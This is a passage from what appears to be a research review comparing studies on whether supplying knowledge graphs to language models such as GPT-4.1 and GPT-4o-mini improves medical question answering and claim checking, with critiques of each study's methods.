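| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 21.3 | 100.0 |

The graph made no clear difference on MedQA. It raised accuracy to almost 100% on the invented facts, where guessing scores 25%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when it supplies information the model lacks.

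The result for invented facts is convincing evidence that models can use supplied facts, but the task was easy. GPT-4.1 had already chosen the relevant relation when it wrote the query, so the answering model only had to match a name in the results with one of four choices. A simple program with no language model scored 100% on a similar test. Graph structure wasn't necessary either, since in another experiment with new facts, models scored 100% whether they received a passage of text or facts that the system had extracted from it into a graph.

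Mandarapu and Kunkunuru explain the MedQA result by saying that the models already knew the facts in PrimeKG. Another possible explanation is that those facts were not what the questions needed. They describe 82% of the queries as successful, which means only that those queries returned something, relevant or not. Distinguishing these explanations would require checking whether the retrieved facts were enough to answer the questions.

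They also put 24 well-known medical facts and 80 invented ones in a single graph. The graph again helped only with the invented facts, but every model scored 100% on the well-known facts without it, so the graph couldn't improve those scores. Facts that models get right only some of the time would be a better test.

It can be hard to tell in advance what a model lacks. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked models about 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. The models still answered about 84% correctly without a graph, largely because parts of a drug's name often indicate what kind of drug it is. Without the graph, they nearly always failed on pivekimab sunirine, whose name doesn't indicate the rare blood cancer it treats, but they answered correctly with it.

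Claim checking gives similar results. Upadhyay and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to check 300 FactKG claims, first without the graph and then with it. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 84.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 74.7% to 84.0% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the improvement came from claims about whether something has a certain property at all, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.1% to 91.4%. A model is unlikely to have learned exactly which properties DBpedia records, but it can look for them in the supplied facts. On claims in which one entity had replaced another, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.1% without the graph to 80.3% with it.

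Part of the improvement may have come from the prompt, which gave the models ten worked examples and instructions to reason step by step along with the graph. Testing the same prompt with an irrelevant graph would show how much the facts themselves added. The models cited particular triples in every response, but Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove that a model used the triple faithfully.

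GPT-4.1-mini showed no improvement on claims that require a chain of facts. The supplied facts all involved an entity named in the claim, so some chains may have been incomplete. With the graph, the model rejected 93.8% of false claims but accepted only 69.9% of true ones. This could happen if it treated a fact it couldn't find as evidence that the claim was false.

In the Milan thesis, GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly 84% of the time when it received a correct path from GCR for a question it had answered wrongly on its own. This shows that it often used the graph to fill gaps. But when the graphs were slightly altered and a suitable path was available, it followed the false answer on 72% of the questions it could answer correctly on its own, and on about 67% to 72% of all questions. It therefore followed the graph no more often on questions it couldn't answer alone than on those it could.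 The questions it couldn't answer may have been harder in other ways, for example because they were ambiguous.

These studies show clearly that a graph helps more when the model lacks the answer. They provide less evidence that the model also relies on the graph more in those cases. If a model can already answer correctly from memory, a graph that repeats the fact can't improve the answer, even if the model uses it. Only a graph that contradicts the model's memory can then reveal whether the model uses it, and GPT-4.1-nano often followed such graphs.

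Most of the evidence also comes from small or older models. The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.2, which only the medical study tested. Newer models store more facts, so they should need public graphs less often, but they may also be better at combining the facts they are given.

None of the studies combines unknown facts with a change to the relations alone. Researchers could adapt the earlier test with an invented object by writing two versions of the input. One would state that an invented drug treats one invented disease and causes another, and the second would swap the two relations. A model would have to use the relations to name the treated disease correctly in both versions.
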